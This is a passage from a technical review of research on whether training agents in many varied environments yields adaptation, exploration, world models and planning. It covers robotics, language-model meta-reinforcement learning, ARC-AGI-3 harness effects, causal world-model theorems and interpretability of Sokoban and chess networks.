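| Observation and history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 94.2 → 72.8 |
| RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 | 95.2 → 81.6 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 | 98.1 → 97.1 |
| Observation and the car's specifications | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 93.2 → 91.3 |

Before the update, a policy with no history was often close behind SPARC. On the rallycross track, it finished with every unseen car and was slightly faster than SPARC. One way of driving evidently suits many cars, so reporting only SPARC's results would have overstated the benefit of adaptation. SPARC's advantage was larger on the much longer Nürburgring.

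The policy that received each car's specifications was the fastest with familiar cars on all three tracks, but with unseen cars it completed the fewest laps on two of the tracks. Its training had not covered specifications like those of a kart, so accurate specifications may have led it to drive badly. A policy that infers a car's behaviour from how the car moves may avoid this problem, because an unusual car can still respond to the steering like a familiar one.

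After the update, SPARC still finished with 97.1 percent of unseen cars, while the policy without history fell to 74.8 percent. SPARC may have worked out the new physics, but the other policies make this less certain. The policy trained on history without the expert's help did worst of all, so access to past observations was not enough. The policy with specifications had no history and no information about the update, yet it lost only about two percentage points. A policy can therefore cope with a change in physics without inferring it, and SPARC's result may be partly due to robustness too. Wiping SPARC's history during a lap, as Akkaya and colleagues did with the hand, would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers did not do this.

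In a further experiment, simulated bodies had to run in winds up to twice as strong as in training. With the HalfCheetah body, SPARC scored 10,018 on average, against 5,725 for the policy without history. With Walker2d, the averages were 2,528 and 2,496, a difference well within the margin of error. Adapting helped some bodies much more than others, although the kind of disturbance was the same.

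### Different physics, same goal

These systems show one mark of agency more clearly than the others, which is pursuing a goal when circumstances change. In one respect they are stronger evidence of it than Procgen or XLand, because a real hand or a robot with sawn-off legs does not come from the generator that produced the training tasks. The hand's memory also held some information about the cube, such as its size, that affected how the hand moved, but this is much less than being able to predict what will happen to the cube.

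Yet, as with the two-door agent, a very simple mechanism can do this. The controller that computes *a* from the ratio of two positions identifies its physics, adjusts its behaviour and reaches its goal with one division and one multiplication.

A robot that acted in order to find something out would be stronger evidence of agency. Control theorists use the term dual control for problems in which an action both steers a system and reveals how it works. Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy for such problems is generally intractable when the policy may depend on the history in any way. The robot hand avoided this difficulty because every attempt to flip the cube also revealed something about the cube's size and friction. The tests on LocoFormer didn't show a robot giving up progress to learn about its body either. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning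 for Legged Robots* (2026) comes closer. It trains robots to identify the parameters of their own bodies through interaction, and reports accurate estimates of many of these parameters on four types of robot. But the designers had set identification as the task, so the result doesn't show that varied physics leads a robot to seek information for some other purpose.

This training also gives a robot no reason to choose between goals. A separate solver chose the cube's moves, a person commands the walking robot's speed and direction, and the racing policies always have to get round the track. In Grigsby and colleagues' experiment with walking figures, training on varied bodies did not prepare the standard agent for new goals.

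## Language-model agents trained across many environments

The robot hand and the XLand agents learned almost everything they could do from simulated experience. A language model, by contrast, has already trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text before it plays its first game, so it can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Several groups have since trained such models further with reinforcement learning in games, websites and software tools, to make them better at learning from their own attempts.

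### What the model already knows

In these experiments, a program describes the situation in words, the model writes an action, often after some written reasoning, and the program returns the result. The exchange accumulates in the context, the text the model can read when it writes the next word, so the context serves as the model's memory. If the model does better on a second attempt because it can read the record of the first, it has adapted in context in the same sense as AdA.

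The source of the ability is harder to identify. Ortega and colleagues argued that one long stream of data can train a predictor to adapt, because stretches of the stream act as different tasks. Text fits that description well, so pretraining may itself be a case of varied tasks producing the ability to adapt. Because the experiments below start from pretrained language models and vary only the later training, they can show that training in many environments improves this ability but not that it creates it.

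Pretraining also makes it hard to keep a task out of training, because a model that has never played a game may still have read about it. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models rely on this kind of knowledge. In some of its text games the words mislead the player, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Reversing only the wording of ordinary games, while leaving the rules alone, reduced performance by 68.8 percent. For an agent trained from scratch, "poison" and "water" would be arbitrary symbols, and swapping them before training would make no difference.

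### ORBIT

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the RL² recipe to Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. Its method, ORBIT, gives the model three trials (called "episodes") in a row on the same game and keeps the whole record in its context. The researchers trained the model on five games and tested it on two others.

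| Game | Use | What the player has to find out | Moves per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-paper-scissors | training | how often the opponent plays each move | 5 |
| Minesweeper | training | where the mines are | 8 |
| Hangman | training | a word, letter by letter | 10 |
| Wordle | training | a word, from marks on each guess | 10 |
| Blackjack | training | which cards are in the deck | 4 |
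| Maze | test | a route, seeing only the neighbouring cells | 9 |
| Mastermind | test | a three-digit code, from marks on each guess | 3 |

The reward R is the number of successful trials out of three, with no points for partial progress. To update the weights, the training program has the model play the same game four times over, with three trials each time, and compares each run with the average:

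$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R^{(j)}$$

Suppose the four runs have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. The average is 1, so the last run scores +1 and the first scores −1. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the last run more likely, including its moves in a first trial that failed but in which it learned something useful.

The main baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, which rewarded each attempt separately. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter models succeeded on their third attempt.

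| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate also rose from trial to trial in both games, which is the evidence for adaptation. The ordinary model's success rate soon levelled off or fell.

Mastermind shows why carrying information between trials matters. The code consists of three different digits from 1 to 6, which gives 120 possibilities. Each guess has nine possible answers, one of which is a win, so even a perfect player can find at most 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of the codes, or 61 percent, in three guesses. To find the rest, a player needs a second trial and has to use the answers from the first. Three trials allow nine guesses, which should be more than enough for a player that uses every answer, so ORBIT's 59 percent success rate on the third trial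 still leaves much of the information unused.

Mastermind is closer to the training games than the maze is. Wordle marks each letter as correct, misplaced or absent, and Mastermind gives the number of correct and misplaced digits, so a model that has learned to reason from Wordle's marks has a head start. None of the training games involves finding a route. ORBIT's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was 38 points in Mastermind but only 10 in the maze, where practice at unrelated games had already produced most of the improvement. The case for a general ability to learn from failed attempts would be stronger if the larger lead had come in the maze.

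Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 14 billion weights. Larger models did better, mostly on the third trial, and the largest sometimes did worse on the first. The 14-billion-weight model matched GPT-5.2, a much more expensive OpenAI model, on the average of the two games. To compare sizes, the researchers picked the version of each model that did best on the third trial of the test games themselves, which inflates the scores somewhat.

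ORBIT shows that rewarding a series of trials works better than rewarding separate attempts when the games are the same. It did not vary the number of training games, so it doesn't show how much five games add over one, or whether fifty would add more.

### Whether exploration improved

To measure exploration, Lin and colleagues counted how many new maze cells a model visited after failing.

| Model | New cells in trial 2, after one failure | New cells in trial 3, after two failures |
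| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

ORBIT explored the most, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for about four fifths of the increase in the second trial and three fifths in the third. The averages also cover different mazes for each model, since each failed on different ones. ORBIT solved more mazes, so the ones it failed on were probably harder, which could raise or lower its count.

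In one example, the model failed twice, wrote a short account of both routes, and then took a new route that reached the goal. Lin and colleagues say that this behaviour emerged from the training objective alone, without an instruction to reflect. But their prompt told the model that the task would stay the same and that it should use information from earlier attempts to succeed faster. The model had also learned from pretraining how people write about their mistakes. Training on the games evidently made it better at acting on such accounts, but it may not have learned to write them from the games.

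So exploration was slightly better than with ordinary training. The model may have improved more at using what earlier trials revealed, at least in Mastermind, where the model with ordinary training had the same number of guesses but did much worse by the third trial.

### How the reward treats early failures

Other methods also train over several attempts but reward them differently. LaMer, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives the model up to three trials and stops at the first success. A success in a later trial counts for less. If $g^{(n)}$ is the reward in trial n, counting from 0, training maximises

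$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, g^{(0)} + \gamma\, g^{(1)} + \gamma^2 g^{(2)} \Big]$$

with γ usually set at 0.6. *MAGE* (2026) has the model face the same opponent several times, draws the opponents from a pool, and bases the reward on the last attempt.

These choices can change which behaviour is best. For example, one player might have an even chance of success on every trial. Another might spend most of the first trial looking around, so it succeeds 20 percent of the time on that trial and 90 percent on each later one. With three trials and a reward of 1 for each success, their expected totals are as follows.

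| Reward | Even chance every time | Looks around first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaMer, γ = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| LaMer, γ = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Number of successes, as in ORBIT | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Last trial only, as in MAGE | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At γ = 0.6, looking around first isn't worthwhile in this example, although the game and the number of trials are the same in every row. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the best value of γ was 0.6 for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and for Webshop, a simulated online shop, but 0.9 for Minesweeper.

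They compared LaMer with several kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning, using a model with 4 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by LaMer and by the strongest baseline.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 41.6 → 43.6 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 52.0 → 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 → 54.9 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 66.4 → 74.4 |
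| Webshop | 73.4 → 74.6 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 84.4 → 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this pattern from an agent that gives up some early reward for information, which AdA never clearly did. But a difference in practice could also explain it. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each weight update. In ordinary training all 24 were first attempts, while in LaMer eight were first attempts and the rest were later ones, so LaMer had a third as much practice at succeeding on the first attempt. Telling the same LaMer model that it had one attempt, and then that it had three, would help separate the two explanations.

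The matched number of attempts makes this a fair test of the reward, although LaMer took about twice as long to train because its trials must run one after another. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the models' sequences of moves varied. The original language model showed the most variety but solved the fewest tasks. Ordinary training made behaviour much more uniform, and LaMer fell in between. Although this variety makes exploration possible, random play also produces it.

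LaMer also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on new kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The models were trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. With LaMer, they succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away in 81.0 percent of cases, compared with 58.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the chore involving two objects, the success rates were 50.2 percent and 36.0 percent. The cooling task was not very different from the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it away.

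Between trials, LaMer writes a reflection on what went wrong, and training rewards reflections that lead to success on the next trial. With only these reflections in its context, the model solved 80.5 percent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 69.5 percent when it had only the full record of earlier trials. Reflections also worked better than the record in the other two environments. Part of LaMer's memory is in plain sentences, whereas AdA kept what it learned in activations that nobody can read directly. However, a readable reflection doesn't prove that the model acted for the reason stated in it.

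*Connect the Dots* (2026) changes the task between attempts but keeps the environment the same. In one of its test environments, the agent has to make a series of chemical elements using recipes that it must first discover. A recipe found while making one element may help with the next, so the agent benefits from exploring beyond what the current task needs. This is closer to working life than three tries at one puzzle, since a new employee also faces different tasks in the same surroundings.

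### More environments or more practice

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest study of how the number of environments affects training. Its 400 environments are programs that each generate endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and check the answers. *RLVE* set aside 50 environments for testing, formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones, and trained four language models on each collection under identical conditions.

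Performance on the 50 held-out environments improved for all four models with every increase in the number of training environments, up to 256. Even a single environment can supply unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the gains. The larger collections contained more kinds of problem, but they were also more likely to include an environment closely resembling one in the test set, as with AdA's larger task pool. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain is general.

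The training program also raised the difficulty once the model had solved at least 90 percent of the problems at its current highest level. The models did worse when Zeng and colleagues instead drew problems from a fixed range of difficulties that included every level the models had reached. Varied tasks worked better with a curriculum, as they did in XLand.

*RLVE* measures zero-shot generalisation, because the model gives only one answer to each problem. *ORBIT* allows several trials but uses only one set of games. Testing whether more environments improve in-context adaptation would require training some models on one game and others on many, then comparing how much each improves from trial to trial.

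*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) instead kept the number of problems fixed, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 coding problems that were either all of one kind or split among four kinds. Training on the mixture led to better results on mathematics, which was outside the training domain.

Work on software tools has used many more environments. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. The big gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that. About half of the rise came from a single test, web search, where the score went from 7 to 47 percent. If the larger sets also brought more training, some of the rise is due to practice, and the slowdown after 500 may reflect the amount of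 practice as much as the variety of environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns at a much smaller scale. It applied the same training procedure to 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so even if every environment added the same gain, the second step's gain would be only 40 percent of the first's. A smaller second gain is therefore not by itself a sign of diminishing returns.

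### The same logic in words and pictures

A large set of environments can still lack variety. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that agents trained in environments that are too alike may learn surface patterns instead of ways of interacting that generalise. In a more controlled study, *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues built two versions of the same set of environments. Both had the same underlying logic, but one described each situation in text and the other showed it as an image. For each version, they trained separate models on single environments and one model on all the environments together.

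| Version | Separate models, average score | One model for all, average score | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | 1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | 10.7% |

Mixing the environments did little harm in text and considerably more with images, so conflicting rules can't fully explain the harm. Zhu and colleagues also compared the directions in which different environments pushed the model's weights. With images, some pairs of environments pushed in strongly opposite directions, even though their logic was the same as in text.

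When a game is shown as an image, the model first has to work out what the image shows. Adding a written summary of the situation raised an untrained model's success on single-step tasks from 13.5 to 31.7 percent, while adding the rules instead raised it only to 19.8 percent. Many failures that look like an inability to learn a game apparently came from misreading the board.

Zhu and colleagues then increased the number of image environments up to 200 while keeping total compute fixed, and performance went up and down. More environments meant less practice on each, as in Banyan, and they acknowledge that the models may not have trained enough on some of them. A further experiment partly separates the effect of practice from that of variety. They broke the models' behaviour into 72 core abilities, such as identifying a target's position, and chose 30 environments that together covered all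 of them, avoiding ones that were redundant or pushed the weights in opposite directions. For comparison, they picked another 30 at random from the existing categories. The table gives results in held-out environments for a model with 4 billion weights.

| Training environments | Single-step success | Multi-step score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
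| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 chosen by ability, ignoring conflicts | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Both sets of 30 allowed the same amount of practice per environment, so practice doesn't explain why the chosen set did better. On multi-step tasks, which are the most like an agent's work, only the model trained on the chosen 30 did better than the untrained model. Results were similar for a larger model with 8 billion weights, except that training on all 200 environments also helped slightly on multi-step tasks. The number of environments seems to be a poor measure of diversity here, as the number of tasks was in Turnbull and Simon's regression problems.

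### AutoEnv's 36 environments

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang and colleagues also reach a discouraging conclusion about scale, but on weaker evidence. They had language models write small text games at an average cost of $4.12 each, and kept 36 games with 358 levels. The games differ in their rules, their rewards, and how much the player can see. Seven language models earned 12 to 49 percent of the available reward.

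Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of improving an agent in each game, mostly by having another model rewrite the agent's prompt or program based on how the agent played. On six games, the best method raised the average score by about 8 points. On all 36, the best method raised it by 3.0 points, from 39.4 to 42.4. They conclude that the benefit of any fixed learning method shrinks quickly as environments become more diverse.

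But the two results come from different language models, and the researchers tried eight methods on the six games and only four on the 36. More importantly, the agent improves in each game separately. Adding a thirty-seventh game would change the average but not the results in the other 36, so this is not a case of varied training making learning harder. A graph in the paper shows the average gain falling steadily as more games are included, because they are added in order of gain, starting with the largest, and an average taken that way can't rise, whatever the games are like.

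The experiment does show that different methods suit different games. Choosing the best of the four methods for each game would have brought the average to 47.75 percent, though some of that result is luck because the choice is made after seeing the scores. It is still unknown what determines the best method for a game and whether an agent could choose it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The studies so far tested models on games chosen by the people who trained them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from an outside group, the ARC Prize Foundation. Agents have to explore unfamiliar games, infer the rules and goals, and plan effective actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). AdA received its goal as an input, but agents in ARC-AGI-3 must find out what counts as winning, so they have to gather information during play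 to score well. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so wasteful exploration lowers it.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent.

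That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can reread later. The standard harness lets a model keep the notes it chooses. Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter from OpenAI that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

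OpenAI had found something similar with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another, compaction, that condenses a long context so that play can continue. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The model's weights were unchanged. As with AdA, memory made a large difference to how well the agent adapted, and here the designers of the harness supplied much of that memory. A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 percent without it.

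Even on the standard harness, the rise since March is far too large to be noise, but the public record doesn't show whether training in more varied environments caused it. OpenAI has not disclosed which environments Astra trained in, how many there were, or how closely they resembled the benchmark's games. Astra may also differ from the March models in size, training text, and how long it trained to reason. Any of these differences could raise the score. So could extra practice on small puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which would make the training less diverse.

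To attribute an agent's abilities to diverse environments, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the range of their environments and run both in the same harness. Zeng and colleagues trained such models on a small scale. The largest had about 7 billion weights, and the problems it was given came with instructions.

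## World models and planning inside the trained agents

Test scores measure how well an agent performs, but not what happens inside it. In principle, a table listing an action for every goal and history could match any deterministic agent without containing anything that looks like a world model or a plan. But no network can store a separate entry for every possible XLand game, so a capable agent has to reuse something across tasks. It might reuse a model that predicts the results of its actions, or only a set of shortcuts, like the local regularities that were enough in Kumar and colleagues' tile game.

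Some researchers have proved that if an agent performs well enough across enough situations, its choices must contain accurate information about how its world works. Others have looked for plans inside trained networks.

### Performing well when the environment changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some facts about its surroundings and then makes a single decision. They ask what the agent must have learned if it still chooses well after someone interferes with those surroundings.

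Suppose the agent can see a barometer and wins 1 point if it bets correctly on whether there will be a storm. Storms come on 20 percent of days, and the needle usually falls before one, so a low needle is normally a good reason to bet on a storm. But if someone holds the needle down, the chance of a storm stays at 20 percent, and the best bet is that there won't be one. An agent that had learned only that low needles and storms go together would still bet on a storm.

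An observer who sees only the agent's bets can recover the 20 percent chance of a storm. She tells the agent that someone will hold the needle down, and that with probability 1 − q someone will also bring about a storm. The chance of no storm is now 0.8q. The agent should bet against a storm when 0.8q is above 0.5 and on one when it is below, so its bet should switch at q = 0.625. From that switching point, the observer calculates that the chance of no storm with the needle held down is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If she repeats the test with the needle held up and gets 0.8 again, she learns that moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

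The proof applies this method to one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. If the agent always chooses optimally, the method recovers all the causal relationships that affect the reward, with their probabilities. If the agent's choices fall short of optimal by a small amount δ, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

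The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to choose well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. The agent is told what has changed, but this makes the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. The result can fail for a few finely tuned environments. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the agent's surroundings, which rules out mazes, XLand and most other reinforcement learning tasks. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction.

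### Choices between long goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose actions affect the world and whose goals vary while the world's rules stay the same. The world has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

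The proof uses the agent's choices between goals as measurements. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the lamp lights at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds when the lamp lights more than k times. The agent can't influence whether the lamp lights, so its best choice is the button with the better odds.

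| k | Chance of at most k lights | Chance of more than k lights | Best button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | blue |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | blue |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | red |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | red |

An observer who doesn't know the lamp's probability sees an optimal agent switch from blue to red at k = 3. Only probabilities between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce that switch. With 100 pulls the agent switches at k = 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

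A less competent agent's choices reveal less, because it may press the wrong button when the odds are close. If it only has to reach half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), a switch at k = 3 in ten pulls narrows the probability only to between about 0.20 and 0.42. Its choices are still informative because it can't press the wrong button when the odds are very unequal.

By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the world's whole transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. For a transition with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

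$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten pulls give a depth of 21 because each pull takes two subgoals and the button adds one. For the lamp with δ = 0.5, the limit falls from 0.20 at depth 21 to 0.065 at depth 201. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain accurate information about its world if it stays equally competent on very long goals.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent with only one-step goals, no matter how many different ones it can reach. To make a lamp light on the next step, for example, the agent has to know which of several levers is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all the levers are equally good, any choice is optimal, whether they work 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. In Lange and Sprekeler's grid worlds, variety produced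 searching only when the agents had enough time, so in both cases the length of a task matters as well as the range of tasks.

The two theorems also concern different kinds of diversity. Richens and Everitt vary the environment, while Richens and colleagues vary the goals. According to Richens and colleagues, coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two features of the world always change together, an agent can predict and plan without knowing which causes the other, until something interferes with one of them.

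### How much the theorems prove

It's hard for a real agent to stay competent on every very deep goal. Suppose an agent is 1 percent less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at some step, and a goal requires that step 500 times in a row. Its chance of reaching the goal is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, of the best possible chance. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a general result of this kind. For any imperfect policy that is deterministic and has no memory of the past, and any δ below 1, the policy falls below the required standard on some sufficiently deep goal. So for such policies, we can't get ever more accurate models by considering ever deeper goals. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which holds for a fixed depth. The result doesn't cover agents with memory, such as those trained with RL².

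Lu and colleagues suggest looking at one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may depend heavily on what happens when it logs in or submits an order, and very little on what happens on most other pages. If it performs well on goals that isolate one transition, an observer can estimate that transition's probability with an error of roughly 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, even if the agent fails elsewhere. However, their procedure for certifying a transition takes its true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's information only where that probability is already known.

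The condition of Richens and colleagues is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, not all the goals up to depth n. They also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents that did not meet the condition. These agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

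These agents already had world models, though, which they learned from the random steps and used to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when the designers have built one into the agent, but not that an agent trained only by reward would develop one.

A more basic limit, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For the lamp, an observer needs only the agent's eleven answers, red or blue, for k from 0 to 10. A card with those answers printed on it would contain the same information about the lamp. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the agent is a large store of responses. It implies that an observer can calculate the world's rules from such a store if it is good enough.

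*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, although their choices give less accurate estimates. The paper also points out that the goals in the original proof require an agent to tell which of two events is more likely, as with the lamp, rather than to move intelligently around the world.

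The same paper extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully see, with a different version of the goals. This matters for in-context adaptation, which depends on hidden facts. An agent that enters an unfamiliar world lacks the information to meet the standard at once. But if it met the standard after several trials in each of many worlds with different rules, its memory would have to contain whatever distinguishes one world's rules from another's, because its weights are the same in every world. The cube size that Akkaya and colleagues read from their robot hand's memory is a small example of such information.

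Both theorems also assume that an agent is competent and derive the information it must have, without covering how it becomes competent. Richens and Everitt write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward signal may not be enough for it to learn one. The training data may also lack the information needed to tell cause from correlation. The gap between incentive and learning can be large. After training on a huge variety of chemistries, the Alchemy agents still scored about the same as a random player.

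### A plan inside a Sokoban network

To find out whether a network uses a model to plan, researchers have to look inside it. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Planning is useful in Sokoban because the player can't pull a box. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a careless move can make the level unsolvable many steps before the failure becomes obvious.

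Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from reward alone. Their network, the DRC, is a recurrent network with no built-in simulator or search procedure. Its memory has the same grid layout as the level. The usual version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, updating its memory each time.

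The first evidence was behavioural. When Guez and colleagues gave the trained network extra rounds of computation, it solved more levels of medium difficulty. A network that only had fixed reactions to the current picture would gain nothing from extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the experiment on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes, and forced the network to stand still for up to eight steps at the start. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network could by then solve more of the medium levels without waiting.

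Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a DRC agent that was trained on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3 percent of new levels from the same basic set. For each square, they trained a simple probe to predict from the network's memory whether a box would later be pushed off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's route. Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of what the agent is going to do.

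A successful probe doesn't by itself prove that the network has a plan, because the whole level is visible and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the solution itself. Bush and colleagues therefore used simple probes and also changed the network's memory. When they used the patterns that the probes had found to write a different route into the memory, the agent tended to follow it, so those patterns helped to determine its actions. The patterns also developed during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

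*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail, in a DRC network that also trained on 900,000 levels. Parts of the network's memory, called path channels, store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. Some of the network's weights link each square to the square a push would move the box to. In each round of computation, these weights extend the stored paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, the network weakens the path's last few steps, which lets another path replace it.

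This partly answers the objection about the printed card. The weights hold part of a transition model, where a push moves a box, and the network uses it to build a plan before acting. The mechanism also works beyond the training levels, which a store of solutions to familiar levels couldn't do. The area inside the walls was never larger than 8 by 8 squares in training, but when the researchers strengthened two sets of weights by 20 percent, the network solved some zigzag levels as large as 25 by 25.

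### How many levels it takes

The 900,000 levels have different layouts but the same rules and goal. Guez and colleagues also trained networks on large, medium and small sets of levels and tested them on new ones. They describe the network's success after training on a small number of levels as surprising. In their experiment, a network could learn a useful skill without the largest set of levels.

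However, they measured the share of new levels that the networks solved, and a network could solve some levels with simple habits, such as pushing a box towards the nearest target. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many levels a network must train on before it plans. Applying Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions to networks trained on 100, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would test this more directly.

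### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a single task by this field's definition because it has one set of rules, one goal and one usual starting position, although its players meet an enormous number of positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) is a study of the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines this network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues used the network without the search and examined whether it looks ahead to later moves in the single forward pass it uses to pick a move.

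The researchers chose tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead. For example, a player might have to give up a piece now to deliver checkmate two moves later. The network processes the board square by square, so they could test how much each square mattered. They replaced the network's activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position and measured how much this reduced its preference for the correct move. The effect was unusually large for squares that a piece would move to later in the best line.

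Two other findings support this result. The researchers found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier moves, and disabling them made the network worse at finding the correct move. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations.

Jenner and colleagues note three limits to their evidence of look-ahead. They chose puzzles in which looking ahead was especially useful, so the results don't show how often the network does it in ordinary positions. They traced only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other domains do.

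*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines, although both varied a great deal between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, in which another move beats the correct one in the network's final choice. It attributes these failures to learned priors that override look-ahead, so a network can contain a planning mechanism that does not always determine its move.

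### Whether planning requires diverse tasks

The chess network learned to look ahead without variety in rules or goals. The Sokoban network learned to plan under the same condition, although its layouts varied. Planning therefore doesn't require diverse rules or goals, though it may require another kind of task diversity.

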